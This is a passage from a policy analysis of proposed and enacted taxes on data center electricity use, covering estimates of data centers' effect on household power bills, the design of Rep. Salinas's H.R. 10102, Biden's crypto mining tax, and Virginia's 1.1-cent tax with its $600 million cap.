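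In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled the country's power plants hour by hour, with and without data centers. They found that existing data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% nationally. They assume that energy makes up about half of the retail price, so retail prices rise by about half the percentage that wholesale prices do.

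The table applies each estimate to the $1,730 a year that a home using 10,000 kWh would have paid in 2025.

| Study | What changes | Residential price | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Data center capacity in a state doubles | 3.5% lower | $61 less |
| NCEA (Ryu and Hiatt) | Data center capacity in a utility's territory doubles | 0.62% higher | $11 more |
| Kay and colleagues | All existing data centers, compared with none | 1% to 3% higher | $17 to $52 more |
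| Meeks and colleagues | Data centers arrive in a utility's territory | 2.1% higher | $36 more |
| Georgia Tech (Yue and Zeng) | Data centers arrive in a county whose utility serves few others | 3.6% higher | $62 more |

The studies also disagree about which utilities' customers are affected. Meeks and colleagues find the effect concentrated among investor-owned utilities, where average rates rose 5.6%. Ryu and Hiatt find no significant effect at those utilities, only at cooperatives and city-owned ones. They describe their retail results as associations, not proof of cause. Until someone reconciles these findings, it is too early to say which customers are most exposed.

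All of the estimates are far below 267%, and most are small enough to be hard to distinguish from the other things that change a power bill. Data centers have probably raised bills a little on average, and by more in some places, which supports only a much weaker version of Warren's premise.

### Why the forecasts are so much worse

Most of these studies use data that end in 2024, just before the largest increases. The jump in PJM's capacity price reached customers in June 2025. In 2026, data centers were adding $10.48 per MWh to wholesale costs there through the capacity market alone. For a home that uses 10,000 kWh (10 MWh) a year, that is about $105 annually, more than any figure in the table.

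Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) found no significant effect on prices in a sample of more than 2,000 data centers, but qualified the finding as "not yet". Its data also end in 2024, and most of the sites were traditional data centers. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that local electricity prices rise, but later than jobs and construction. A delay makes sense, since utilities need time to build equipment and get regulators' approval to charge for it.

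The scale has also grown. Watten and colleagues count 21.3 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) of data center capacity added across the lower 48 states in the ten years to 2024. PJM forecasts slightly more than that in its region alone for 2028/29.

In the early years, much of the grid had spare capacity for data centers. As that capacity runs out, prices climb faster than demand. Kay and colleagues estimate that wholesale prices could be 20% higher by 2028 with moderate construction. They could be 50% higher if every announced data center opened and ran at full power around the clock, which the researchers consider highly implausible. By their rule that household prices rise half as much as wholesale prices, households would pay about 10% more for electricity in the first case and 25% more in the second.

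Kay and colleagues find that data centers in Texas had added less than $1 per MWh to wholesale prices, probably because developers had built so many new power plants. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen by 2030 if all 371 data center projects announced in the state went ahead. The projects total 38.9 GW, of which about 8 GW already operates. In the paper's main case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh (more than $16 per MWh) during the summer half of the year. Wholesale prices account for 68% of that increase and new transmission lines for the rest.

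Under other weather conditions, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. It falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants next to the data centers, so the increase depends a good deal on what Texas allows and how fast it builds.

Even if many announced projects never open, wholesale prices could still rise substantially. In the same model, building only a quarter of the projects produces about 60% of the increase (0.67 cents instead of 1.12).

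McCullough cites a 2024 study in which Virginia's rates rise by as much as 70% over a decade if nobody invests in new power plants and lines to meet the demand. That condition makes the forecast more of a warning than a prediction. The forecasts are less reliable than the studies of past prices because they depend on guesses about how many data centers open and how quickly supply grows. But the studies of past prices can't rule out the forecast increases, because they cover a period when the grid had more spare capacity.

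PJM is the region where the forecasts have started to come true. Its total wholesale cost reached $136.53 per MWh in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier. E&E News reported the increase under the headline *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*, but January's cold weather accounts for much of that increase.

### Other reasons bills have risen

Natural gas had the largest effect on bills in the early 2020s. Its price spiked after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity. Fuel and purchased power made up about half of the increase in utilities' costs between 2019 and 2023, according to Berkeley Lab figures that Masley quotes. The price of gas dropped after the spike, but in 2023 fuel and purchased power still cost utilities about 30% more than in 2019.

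Average electricity prices in California rose nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, which Watten and colleagues attribute largely to the cost of wildfires and of making the grid safer. Kay and colleagues estimate the effect of data centers on the state's wholesale price at less than $0.75 per MWh, even under their highest assumption. Storms have added to bills in other states, but the repair costs vary so much from year to year that a national figure would mean little.

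Old equipment is a more widespread cause of higher bills. Utilities across the country are replacing poles, wires and transformers, and the parts have become more expensive. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, Latitude Media reports, and they want to spend $1.4 trillion through 2030. Some of the new equipment is for data centers, though, so not all of that money can be counted as a separate cause.

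Farrell instead blames the utility monopoly model. In his *Time* essay, he writes that rates have risen 30% in five years and that the typical household pays an extra $300 a year. The $300 is the whole increase, and he doesn't say how much of it a better system would have avoided. His argument about utilities' incentives also applies to data centers, and he warns that utilities' plans for serving them threaten to raise bills further. If he is right, the monopoly model and data centers each worsen the other's effect on bills.

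These figures cover different years and different kinds of customers, so it isn't possible to add them up and attribute the rest of the increase to data centers. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a research review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, emphasizes that the mix of causes also varies by region. Gas and wildfires caused most of the increase in bills before 2025, and data centers have since become one of the main causes in PJM.

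### A national tax and a regional problem

Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers added about $5 per MWh to the wholesale price in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, $4 in the Pacific Northwest, and less than $1 in Texas. A flat federal tax would charge data centers the same rate in every region. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per kWh, or $10 per MWh, the tax would be more than ten times the estimated price increase in Texas and about twice the increase in Virginia.

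(That comparison is only a rough guide to the harm, because a small price increase applies to every customer's power and not just the data center's.)

The rate also wouldn't reflect cost differences within a state. Zhou and colleagues tested the same 5 GW of new demand at six places in Texas. With well-planned construction, the yearly cost of the plants and lines needed to serve it ranged from $137 million near Austin to $252 million at Childress, in northwest Texas. The tax would be the same at both sites because they would use the same amount of electricity.

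Paying the money out raises a similar problem. If every American household got an equal share, a family in Maine, whose bill rose for other reasons, would receive as much as a family in Maryland. Congress could send more to the regions where data centers have raised bills most, but it would need an agreed way to measure those increases. Researchers who have tried to measure them don't yet agree even on which utilities' customers pay more.

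Still, the regional pattern supports one good argument for Warren's federal tax over state taxes. Virginia can tax the data centers within its borders, but it has little reason to send the money to households in Maryland or New Jersey that pay more because of them. Only Congress can tax data centers in one state and compensate people in another.

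## How a federal tax on data center electricity would work

The bill in Congress closest to the tax Warren described is H.R. 10102, which Andrea Salinas, a Democratic representative from Oregon, introduced on 13 August 2026, eleven weeks after Warren's op-ed. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would charge data centers one cent for every kilowatt-hour they use. Two sentences of the bill impose the tax, and most of the rest divides the money equally among five federal funds, with none going toward power bills.

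The bill has not advanced since Salinas introduced it. FastDemocracy (2026), which tracks legislation, shows that it was referred that day to the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes, and to two other committees. LegiScan (2026) lists Salinas as the only sponsor. No hearing or vote had been reported by early December. Every unfinished bill dies when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she will probably have to introduce it again. The bill is still worth reading closely because anyone drafting Warren's tax would face the same choices.

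### Choosing what to tax

Congress could tax data centers on the electricity they use, the maximum power they can draw, or what they spend on electricity. Salinas chose the electricity they use, which is easy to check because meters record it. This option is also the closest to what Warren asked for.

The tax is a crude way to target the harm to ratepayers. Data centers raise other people's bills most when power is scarce, but the tax is the same one cent per kilowatt-hour on a mild spring night as on the hottest afternoon of the year. Suppose a 100 MW data center that normally runs at 80% shuts down for the 50 worst hours of the year. That might avoid the need for a lot of expensive grid equipment, but it would save the data center only $40,000 in tax, out of about $7 million. The data center would save far more under a charge on peak demand.

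A company's electricity use is also only a loose measure of how much it gains from AI. The energy needed for a single AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). A company that serves ten times as many requests with the same electricity would owe the same tax. Total electricity use keeps growing anyway, because more people use AI and because newer tasks, such as making video, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The tax would therefore probably bring in more as AI spreads.

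The bill would also tax the electricity used for cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the average American data center in 2024 used 1.45 kWh in total for every kWh its computing equipment used. Buildings that house AI equipment used about 1.15 kWh, because they are newer and have better cooling. For each kWh used by computing equipment, the average building would owe 1.45 cents and the AI building 1.15 cents. A tax meant for AI would therefore charge many hospitals and banks more than AI companies when their computing equipment uses the same amount of electricity.

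### Biden's tax on crypto mining

In 2023, President Joe Biden proposed an excise tax on the money that cryptocurrency mining companies spend on electricity. These companies run large numbers of computers to validate transactions and earn new coins. After a phase-in period, they would have owed 30% of the cost of the electricity they used. The White House (2023) estimated that the tax would raise $3.5 billion over ten years.

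At the average industrial price of 8.62 cents per kWh in 2025, a 30% tax would come to about 2.6 cents, more than twice Salinas's rate. Unlike a tax per kWh, though, the amount would vary with the price. A miner buying hydropower at 4 cents would owe 1.2 cents per kWh, while one paying 10 cents would owe 3 cents. The White House had complained that miners settle in towns with hydropower and use up the clean electricity there, but a percentage tax tends to charge them least in those places. A percentage tax is also harder to apply to companies that generate their own power, because they have no purchase price to tax. The 2024 version would have taxed the value of their electricity, according to *Biden Administration 2025 FY budget proposes Wash Sale Rule for digital assets*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Someone would have had to estimate that value, which a tax per kWh would not require.

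Biden's tax had a different purpose from Warren's. The White House wanted miners to pay for the harm they did to others through pollution and higher power prices, and argued that mining had brought little benefit in return. Such a tax can succeed even if it raises nothing, because miners who shut down also stop doing harm. Warren's tax has to raise money, because she wants families to share in AI's gains. She also wants the US to stay competitive in AI, so it matters to her whether data centers close or move abroad.

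Congress left the mining tax out of its May 2023 debt ceiling deal with Biden. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, called blocking the tax one of the deal's victories (Fortune, 2023). The Treasury proposed it again in March 2024 (Blockworks' *US Treasury once again proposes new crypto tax rules to “modernize” code*), and Congress again did not pass it. The precedent isn't encouraging for a data center tax, because crypto mining avoided the tax despite being a much smaller industry than AI with fewer political allies. But mining never provoked nearly as much anger among residents as data centers do now.

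### What one cent adds up to

A 100 MW data center running at 80% of its capacity uses about 701 million kWh a year (100,000 kilowatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). At a tax of one cent per kWh, it would owe about $7 million a year. A 1,000 MW data center running at the same level would owe about $70 million.

The size quoted in a news story may be the site's grid connection rather than the power it actually draws. Techstrong.it calculates a tax of $8.76 million for 100 MW, assuming full power around the clock. Smith and colleagues put average use at roughly half of the grid connection, which would mean about $4.4 million for a site with a 100 MW connection.

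At the average industrial price, the 701 million kWh would cost about $60 million, so the tax would add nearly 12% to the electricity bill. Virginia charges a similar amount under its own 1.1-cent tax. The federal tax would be a much smaller share of the total cost of running a data center, which includes the computers.

Salinas's one-cent rate would apply in full from the day after the bill became law and stay the same until Congress changed it. With inflation at 3% a year, the tax would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years. The federal gasoline tax, which has the same flaw, has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993.

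### Making bigger data centers pay more

Warren's line "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" could mean a flat rate, like Salinas's, or a rate that rises with size. The second would collect more from the largest sites, but it would also give their owners a reason to make them look smaller.

Suppose Congress charged one cent per kWh on the first 701 million kWh a site used each year and two cents per kWh on everything above that. A 1,000 MW campus running at 80% of capacity would owe about $133 million a year. If its owner could split it into ten separate 100 MW data centers, each would owe about $7 million, and the owner would save $63 million a year while using the same amount of electricity. Large campuses already consist of many buildings, so the split might take little more than separate meters and a few new subsidiaries.

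To stop companies from splitting up a site to avoid a higher rate, Congress could count neighboring buildings with the same owner as one data center. It would have to define "neighboring", and a company could still get the lower rate by spreading its next project across several towns. There also isn't much reason to discourage large sites, because ten 100 MW data centers in the same part of PJM's region raise capacity prices about as much as one 1,000 MW campus. The better argument for a higher rate is that big companies can afford it, but that is a reason to base the rate on the size of the company rather than the site.

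A minimum size creates the same incentive, but the tax at stake is small enough that few owners would redesign a building to avoid it. H.R. 10102 covers any data center with a rated capacity or peak demand above 1 MW, and it taxes all of a covered site's electricity, not just the part above the threshold. A site at exactly 1 MW would therefore owe nothing, while a 1.1 MW site running at 80% would owe about $77,000.

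The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) prefers a minimum of 20 MW, which federal energy regulators have used to define a large load. This would come closer to Warren's aim of focusing on companies that can afford the tax, and would spare many of the shared buildings that hospitals use. But an owner could avoid $7 million a year in tax by dividing a 100 MW campus into six data centers of less than 20 MW each. Public Citizen expects companies to exploit an exemption for small sites, and suggests that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keep a register of small data centers and their owners.

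A flat rate with a tax-free allowance for each company would probably work better than either a rising rate or an exemption for small sites. If the rate were 1 cent per kWh and each company's first 100 million kWh a year were untaxed, a company using 200 million kWh would pay an average of 0.5 cents per kWh, and one using 10 billion would pay 0.99 cents. The allowance would save each company at most $1 million a year. Companies would gain nothing by dividing a campus as long as the law treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one taxpayer.

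### Hard cases

Salinas defines a data center as a facility that "primarily contains" electronic equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information. Her definition does not mention AI, so it covers many buildings that have little to do with Warren's argument.

A data center that runs ordinary cloud software, such as payroll and email, would pay the same rate as one that trains AI models. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of data center electricity in 2030. Some of the remaining electricity would power cooling and networking for AI, but a large part of the tax would still come from other computing.

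Crypto miners would also owe the tax, since their machines process digital information and most commercial mines are well above 1 MW. Salinas's proposal would thus impose a version of Biden's tax on crypto mining, at a lower rate and without mentioning crypto.

Whether a bank owes the tax on its own servers may depend on where it keeps them. If they were in a separate 5 MW building running at 80% of capacity, the bank would owe about $350,000 a year. If it moved the same servers to two floors of its headquarters, it could argue that the building primarily contains offices. That would be true by floor space, but the servers might well use most of the building's electricity, and the bill doesn't specify which measure counts.

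Small users would pay the tax if they shared a building that exceeded the threshold. For example, if thirty companies each drew 0.4 MW in the same 12 MW building, all of their electricity would be taxable, although any of them could run the same equipment in its own building and owe nothing. The bill has no exemptions for hospitals, universities or government agencies.

On-site gas turbines are the case with the most money at stake. H.R. 10102 applies to electricity "used", and the press release *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, 2026) confirms that this includes power generated on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power may serve data centers by 2030, mostly in the US. If all of it were in the US and ran at half capacity on average, it would produce about 66 to 118 billion kWh a year. Exempting it would cost the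 government $660 million to $1.2 billion a year at Salinas's rate and give data centers a financial incentive to leave the grid and burn gas.

Whether a data center with no grid connection should pay the tax depends on what the tax is for. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution think lawmakers should settle that question before taxing AI at all. If the tax is meant to compensate ratepayers, it should probably charge such a site less, because the site doesn't raise PJM's capacity price or need a new transmission line. The site may still harm ratepayers, since it competes with utilities for scarce gas turbines. If the tax is meant to share AI's gains, the site should pay in full, because the source of its electricity doesn't matter.

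### Who would owe the tax

Salinas's bill would impose the tax "on each data center", but it doesn't specify whether the owner, the company operating it or the tenants who use the computers would have to pay. Biden's proposal was clearer, because it would have applied to any company using computers for cryptocurrency mining, whether it owned or leased them.

The simplest approach might be for utilities to add the tax to data centers' power bills and send the money to the government. The account holder, often a landlord such as Digital Realty, would be billed for the tax. A landlord could divide the cost among tenants if its leases allowed it. But utilities don't meter power that a data center makes for itself, so sites with their own turbines would still need to report that power to the IRS.

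If Congress made the operator responsible, one company would report both kinds of power. But Congress would have to define the operator, because one firm may own the building, another may run it, and a third may own the computers and sell their services. Public Citizen raised this problem in comments on Senator Wyden's separate proposal to tax data center revenue. It warned that technology companies could use a loose definition to avoid the tax, and wanted Congress to consider how to treat private equity investors and outside contractors.

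The choice of taxpayer would matter more if each company got a tax-free allowance. A building full of small tenants would get one allowance if the landlord were taxed, but if the tenants were taxed, each would get its own and most might owe nothing.

The government doesn't yet have the records to check companies' tax returns. Ahead of its mandatory survey, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia, and identified 196 companies to question about at least one data center each. EIA told Warren that a second round would cover at least three more states, and that it was asking about on-site generation. The surveys should give Congress a much better idea of how much the tax would raise. But the IRS would still need a meter reading from every site, including those whose owners claim to be below the threshold.

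### How much it would raise

One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh, so a tax of one cent per kWh raises $10 million per TWh. Salinas's office projects $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 TWh of taxed electricity. That matches Berkeley Lab's earlier estimate of data center use in 2023, and data centers have grown a great deal since.

In their June 2026 update, Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. They project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on that amount would raise $3.0 billion, or about $22 for each of the roughly 135 million US households.

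Other estimates for 2025 are higher. The International Data Center Authority puts American use at 256 TWh (E&E News, *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*), and the Energy Institute puts it at nearly 313 TWh (McCarthy, *Data centers use more power in the US*). The table shows how much revenue each estimate implies at Salinas's rate, assuming that nobody uses less electricity because of the tax.

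| Estimate | Year | Electricity used | Revenue at 1¢ per kWh | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas's office | Not stated | 176 TWh | $1.8 billion | $13 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | 234 TWh | $2.3 billion | $17 |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 TWh | $2.6 billion | $19 |
| Energy Institute | 2025 | 313 TWh | $3.1 billion | $23 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2026 | 302 TWh | $3.0 billion | $22 |
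| Smith and colleagues | 2030 | 649 TWh | $6.5 billion | $48 |

The 2030 forecast ranges from 521 to 843 TWh, or $39 to $62 per household. Smith and colleagues leave out crypto mining; including it would raise revenue somewhat, while excluding sites below 1 MW would lower it somewhat.

The corporate income tax requires a larger correction. Companies can normally deduct an excise tax from their profits, so a company that pays the 21% corporate rate saves 21 cents on each dollar of data center tax. If every company paying the tax saved that much, the government would gain only $2.4 billion on net this year, or about $18 per household.

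Even the full $22 is about 1.3% of the $1,730 that a home using 10,000 kWh paid for electricity in 2025. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers had added $17 to $52 a year to the same home's bill. The $22 is near the low end of that range, so one cent is at least a plausible rate for compensating the average household. In PJM's region, however, $22 would cover only about a fifth of the $105 a year that data centers were adding through the capacity market.

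The $3 billion would cover only a small part of Warren's list of uses. It couldn't fund universal health care, since Americans spend more than $5 trillion a year on health care and $3 billion would cover about five hours of that. If a guaranteed job cost the government $50,000 a year, the same money would pay for 60,000 jobs in a country with about 170 million workers. It would do much more for apprenticeships, since federal grants for them have been around $300 million a year. Warren didn't expect this tax to pay for everything on the list, and her wealth tax would raise far more.

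Congress could choose a higher rate. Raising $100 per household this year would take a tax of about 4.5 cents per kWh, roughly half the average industrial price of electricity. At that rate, data centers might use less electricity than before.

### Where Salinas would send the money

H.R. 10102 would split the revenue equally among five funds. Each would get about $352 million a year on Salinas's figures, or $600 million at this year's estimated electricity use.

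- The Land and Water Conservation Fund protects public land and waterways. Salinas's office says $352 million would increase its funding by nearly 40%.
- The Housing Trust Fund builds and preserves homes for people with the lowest incomes, and its funding would more than double.
- The Superfund cleans up hazardous waste sites.
- The Highway Trust Fund pays for roads, bridges and public transit.
- A new Energy Technology Trust Fund would support federal loan guarantees for clean energy, nuclear power and the grid.

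Families would share in AI's gains through these programs, which loosely fits Warren's word "recoup". But the bill offers no specific compensation to households whose power bills have gone up, and it doesn't reserve any money for towns with data centers, despite the "Community Reinvestment" in its name. Only the energy fund is connected to electricity costs. Loan guarantees can make power plants and transmission lines cheaper to finance, which may eventually hold rates down. But Congress would have to approve the spending in a separate law before the fund could use the money.

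### Ways to pay families directly

Congress could give the money to utilities and have them take a fixed amount off every household's power bill, as California already does with revenue from its carbon market. People would see the credit on the same bill as their electricity costs, and they wouldn't have to apply for it. Tenants whose landlords pay for electricity would miss out unless the landlord lowered the rent. A discount on each kWh would be worse than a fixed credit because it would give the most to the homes that use the most power. It would also be tiny, since $22 spread over 10,000 kWh is about a fifth of a cent per kWh.

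Equal payments would reach tenants too. The cheapest way to make them is probably a refundable tax credit, which pays people even if they owe no income tax. The credit would miss people who don't file a return, many of whom are poor. Mailing checks could reach more of them, but the cost of finding and paying people would take a much larger share of a $22 payment than of a $1,000 one. Some families might also find a $22 check more insulting than no payment at all.

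The payments would be larger if fewer people got them. PJM's region has about a fifth of the country's population. If Congress sent all of this year's revenue from a one-cent tax there, each household would get around $110. That is almost exactly what data centers are adding to a typical home's bill through the capacity market, so the money would offset only one kind of cost in one region. Giving the money to the poorest fifth of households nationwide would also provide about $110 each. Public Citizen suggests a similar approach that would use some of the revenue to lower rates for households with low and moderate incomes.

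Public Citizen also suggests adjusting a data center's tax from year to year if its owner or operator reduces residential rates by at least 1%. It doesn't say how large the adjustment should be. Data centers don't set household rates, but they could help lower them by paying for grid upgrades, accepting a higher price for their own power or cutting their use at peak times. This approach would lower families' bills without the money passing through Congress.

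The cost of meeting the 1% target would depend heavily on the size of the utility. For a utility with a million homes that each pay $1,730 a year, cutting rates by 1% would cost $17.3 million. A 100 MW data center would owe only $7 million in tax, so it would be better off paying the tax even if the reward for meeting the target were a full exemption. At a small cooperative with 20,000 homes, the same cut would cost $346,000, so a data center could avoid a $7 million tax for a small fraction of that amount.

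Rates also change for reasons unrelated to data centers. If a fall in the price of natural gas lowered them by 1%, every data center in the area might claim credit. If several data centers share a utility, each would prefer that the others pay to lower rates. Congress could avoid most of these problems by dropping the 1% target and reducing a data center's tax by a dollar for each dollar it pays toward lowering household bills. Families near data centers would then get most of the benefit, while families in other states who also pay more because of data centers would get little or nothing.

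## Virginia's tax on data center electricity

Since 1 July 2026, Virginia has charged data centers 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls it the first statewide tax in the US tied specifically to data center electricity. The tax is close to what Warren asked for, and Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so it is the best real test of her idea so far. The legislature passed the tax less than four weeks after her op-ed, but it came out of a state budget dispute that began months earlier.

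### The budget dispute

Virginia created a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2010 to attract investment after the recession. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 well-paid jobs, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). Qualifying companies pay no sales tax on computers, software, chillers or backup generators. The exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest and hire enough can keep it until 2050.

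In February 2026, the state Senate proposed ending the exemption the following January (Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*). Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the dispute was mostly among Democrats. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats said repeal would amount to breaking a contract with the industry. The House would agree only to add environmental conditions to the exemption, and the legislature adjourned in March without a budget.

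The House dropped even those conditions in June and proposed a study instead, which Spanberger endorsed. On 16 June the Senate made a counteroffer. It would keep the exemption but charge data centers for their diesel backup generators, at $35 to $45 per kilowatt of output, depending on capacity and emission standards. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) gives the expected revenue as $582 million in fiscal 2027 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028. (Virginia's fiscal 2027 runs from July 2026 through June 2027.)

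The generator fee would have encouraged companies to buy fewer or cleaner generators. It would have done little to discourage electricity use, since backup generators are idle most of the time. Don Slaiman of the electrical workers' union, whose members build data centers, thought the fee could harm the industry as much as repealing the exemption would.

Legislators passed the part of a separate bill that directs new data centers to use lower-emission generators. Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax* reports that the rest of the bill failed, including a limit of 500 hours a year on running generators.

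House and Senate leaders settled on the electricity tax on 19 June, with a state shutdown less than two weeks away. They expected it to raise $1.2 billion over two years, about two-thirds of what the generator fee would have raised. The legislature passed the budget three days later, and Spanberger signed it on 30 June.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the deal would raise costs for Virginians, drive away investment and show that Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". The week before, Louise Lucas, the Democrat who led the Senate's side of the negotiations, had described the industry as "trillion-dollar companies who are whining about paying their fair share of taxes". Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, reports that Senate Democrats felt they had leverage because other states were considering their own restrictions, which made the industry's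 usual threat to leave less convincing.

The coalition's complaint about Virginia's reliability is only partly fair. The state kept the sales tax exemption it had promised until 2035, and it had not promised to leave electricity untaxed. But a company that had just opened a data center there now owes more tax than it planned for and can't easily move the building.

### Who pays and how

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), a short item in the state budget, applies from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity owes about $7.7 million a year. If Congress also passed Salinas's one-cent tax, the same site would owe a total of $14.7 million a year, or about a quarter of its electricity bill at the average industrial price.

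The budget defines a data center as a site whose "primary services" are storing, managing and processing digital data in one place. The site must also have equipment for at least 1 MW of power and cooling. As in Salinas's bill, the definition doesn't mention AI. A bank with servers in its headquarters has a better case for avoiding the tax in Virginia than under her bill, because its primary service is banking. The budget also excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services, such as a phone company's switching center.

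Virginia defines who owes the tax much more clearly than Salinas does. Anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data center counts as an operator. If several companies fit that description at one site, the one responsible for the utility account pays. The utility adds the tax to that company's bill as a separate line and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. Wingfield advises companies to check how their leases divide the tax between landlord and tenants.

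Virginia taxes the power a data center generates for itself at the same rate, so a data center can't avoid the tax by leaving the grid. The company responsible for the generators reports its use to the state's environmental agency every three months and pays the tax to the commission every month.

In *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, Steve Haner objects that a data center running entirely on its own solar panels pays as much per kilowatt-hour as one straining the public grid. He is right that the tax neither favors clean power nor relieves the grid. But an equal rate is reasonable for a tax meant to collect money from the industry, and it spares the state from checking where each company's electricity came from.

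### What the $600 million cap does

Data centers pay 1.1 cents on every kilowatt-hour, even after the tax has raised $600 million in a year. News reports often describe the tax as capped at that amount, but the cap limits how much the state can keep. The first $600 million goes into the state's general fund, which pays for ordinary state spending. The rest goes into a separate fund, and the commission returns it to the companies the following fiscal year, after deducting its administrative costs. Each company's share of the refund equals its share of the tax collected.

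The companies receive no interest while they wait, and any interest the fund earns goes to the state.

At 1.1 cents per kWh, the state collects $600 million once data centers have used about 54.5 billion kWh in a year, equivalent to a constant demand of about 6,230 MW. Beyond that point, the industry's total payment after refunds stays the same however much more electricity it uses. The table shows this effect, ignoring administrative costs.

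| Electricity used in a year | Tax collected | State keeps | Refunds | Rate after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion kWh | $440 million | $440 million | None | 1.10¢ per kWh |
| 54.5 billion kWh | $600 million | $600 million | None | 1.10¢ per kWh |
| 70 billion kWh | $770 million | $600 million | $170 million | 0.86¢ per kWh |
| 100 billion kWh | $1.1 billion | $600 million | $500 million | 0.60¢ per kWh |

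A single company that expands still pays more, but it also lowers its competitors' tax. Suppose data centers use 60 billion kWh in total and one company uses 18 billion of that. Its share is 30%, so it pays $180 million after refunds. If it opens new sites that use another 6 billion kWh, its share rises to about 36% and its payment to $218 million. The other companies' payments fall by a total of $38 million, so the state's revenue doesn't change. The expanding company pays about 0.64 cents in tax per additional kWh, well below the official rate.

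TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes the electricity tax as Pigouvian, meaning that it makes companies pay for harm they cause to others. The tax only partly fits that description, because the harm to ratepayers grows as data centers use up spare grid capacity, while a cap on the total tax lowers the amount paid per kilowatt-hour once the industry passes 54.5 billion kWh. The cap makes more sense as a political bargain, since it let legislators tell the industry the most it would have to pay.

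Growth in electricity use could matter a great deal if Virginia renews the tax. News From The States reports that Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, had requests from large customers for 70,000 MW at the end of 2025. Many of the projects behind those requests will never open, but if a tenth of the requested capacity were built and ran at 80%, it would use another 49 billion kWh a year. Adding that to the existing 54.5 billion kWh would cut the rate after refunds to about 0.58 cents per kWh.

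### The tax break Virginia kept

The sales tax exemption was worth $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the most the state can keep from the electricity tax in a year. Its value has more than doubled from $928.6 million in fiscal 2023 because companies are buying more equipment. Wingfield reports that they made $33.2 billion of tax-free purchases in Virginia in fiscal 2025.

Uptime Institute, a data center research and advisory organization, warns against comparing the two figures too directly. The estimate for the exemption relies on companies' own reports and includes money that would have gone to local governments and other uses, while the $600 million all goes to the state's general fund. The exemption's value also rises and falls with construction. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the electricity tax doesn't offset the exemption.

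The exemption is also worth more to a new data center than to an older one of the same size, though both pay the same electricity tax. In fiscal 2025, the exemption saved companies about 5.8% of the price of their equipment. A company that filled a new 100 MW data center with $3 billion of equipment (a hypothetical figure) would save about $175 million upfront, and it would take almost 23 years to pay that much in electricity tax. An older site of the same size that replaced $50 million of equipment a year would save only $2.9 million annually while paying $7.7 million in tax. Virginia now collects more from existing data centers while still subsidizing new ones, even though the anger it is responding to is about growth.

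Whether the exemption is worth its cost depends on how many data centers would have come without it. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research agency, estimated in December 2024 that each dollar of the exemption returned 48 cents in state revenue. In November 2026, it estimated 22 cents. That estimate is based on fiscal 2021 through 2025, when companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year and the business activity that the exemption attracted produced $179.4 million a year in state taxes, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

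That estimate leaves out local taxes, which are a large part of the case for data centers. The state gives up much of the sales tax, but local governments collect property tax. Loudoun County alone expected $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Some of that money would have come without the exemption, but the county has good reason to defend the exemption.

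The exemption also looks better next to Virginia's other incentives. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (2026) reports that the exemption produced more jobs per million dollars than any other type of incentive except grants, though this may only mean that the other incentives are poor value.

### A slow start

The state budgeted for the full $600 million a year. In October the State Corporation Commission told senators that it had collected only about $26 million of the roughly $100 million the tax should have raised for July and August (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*).

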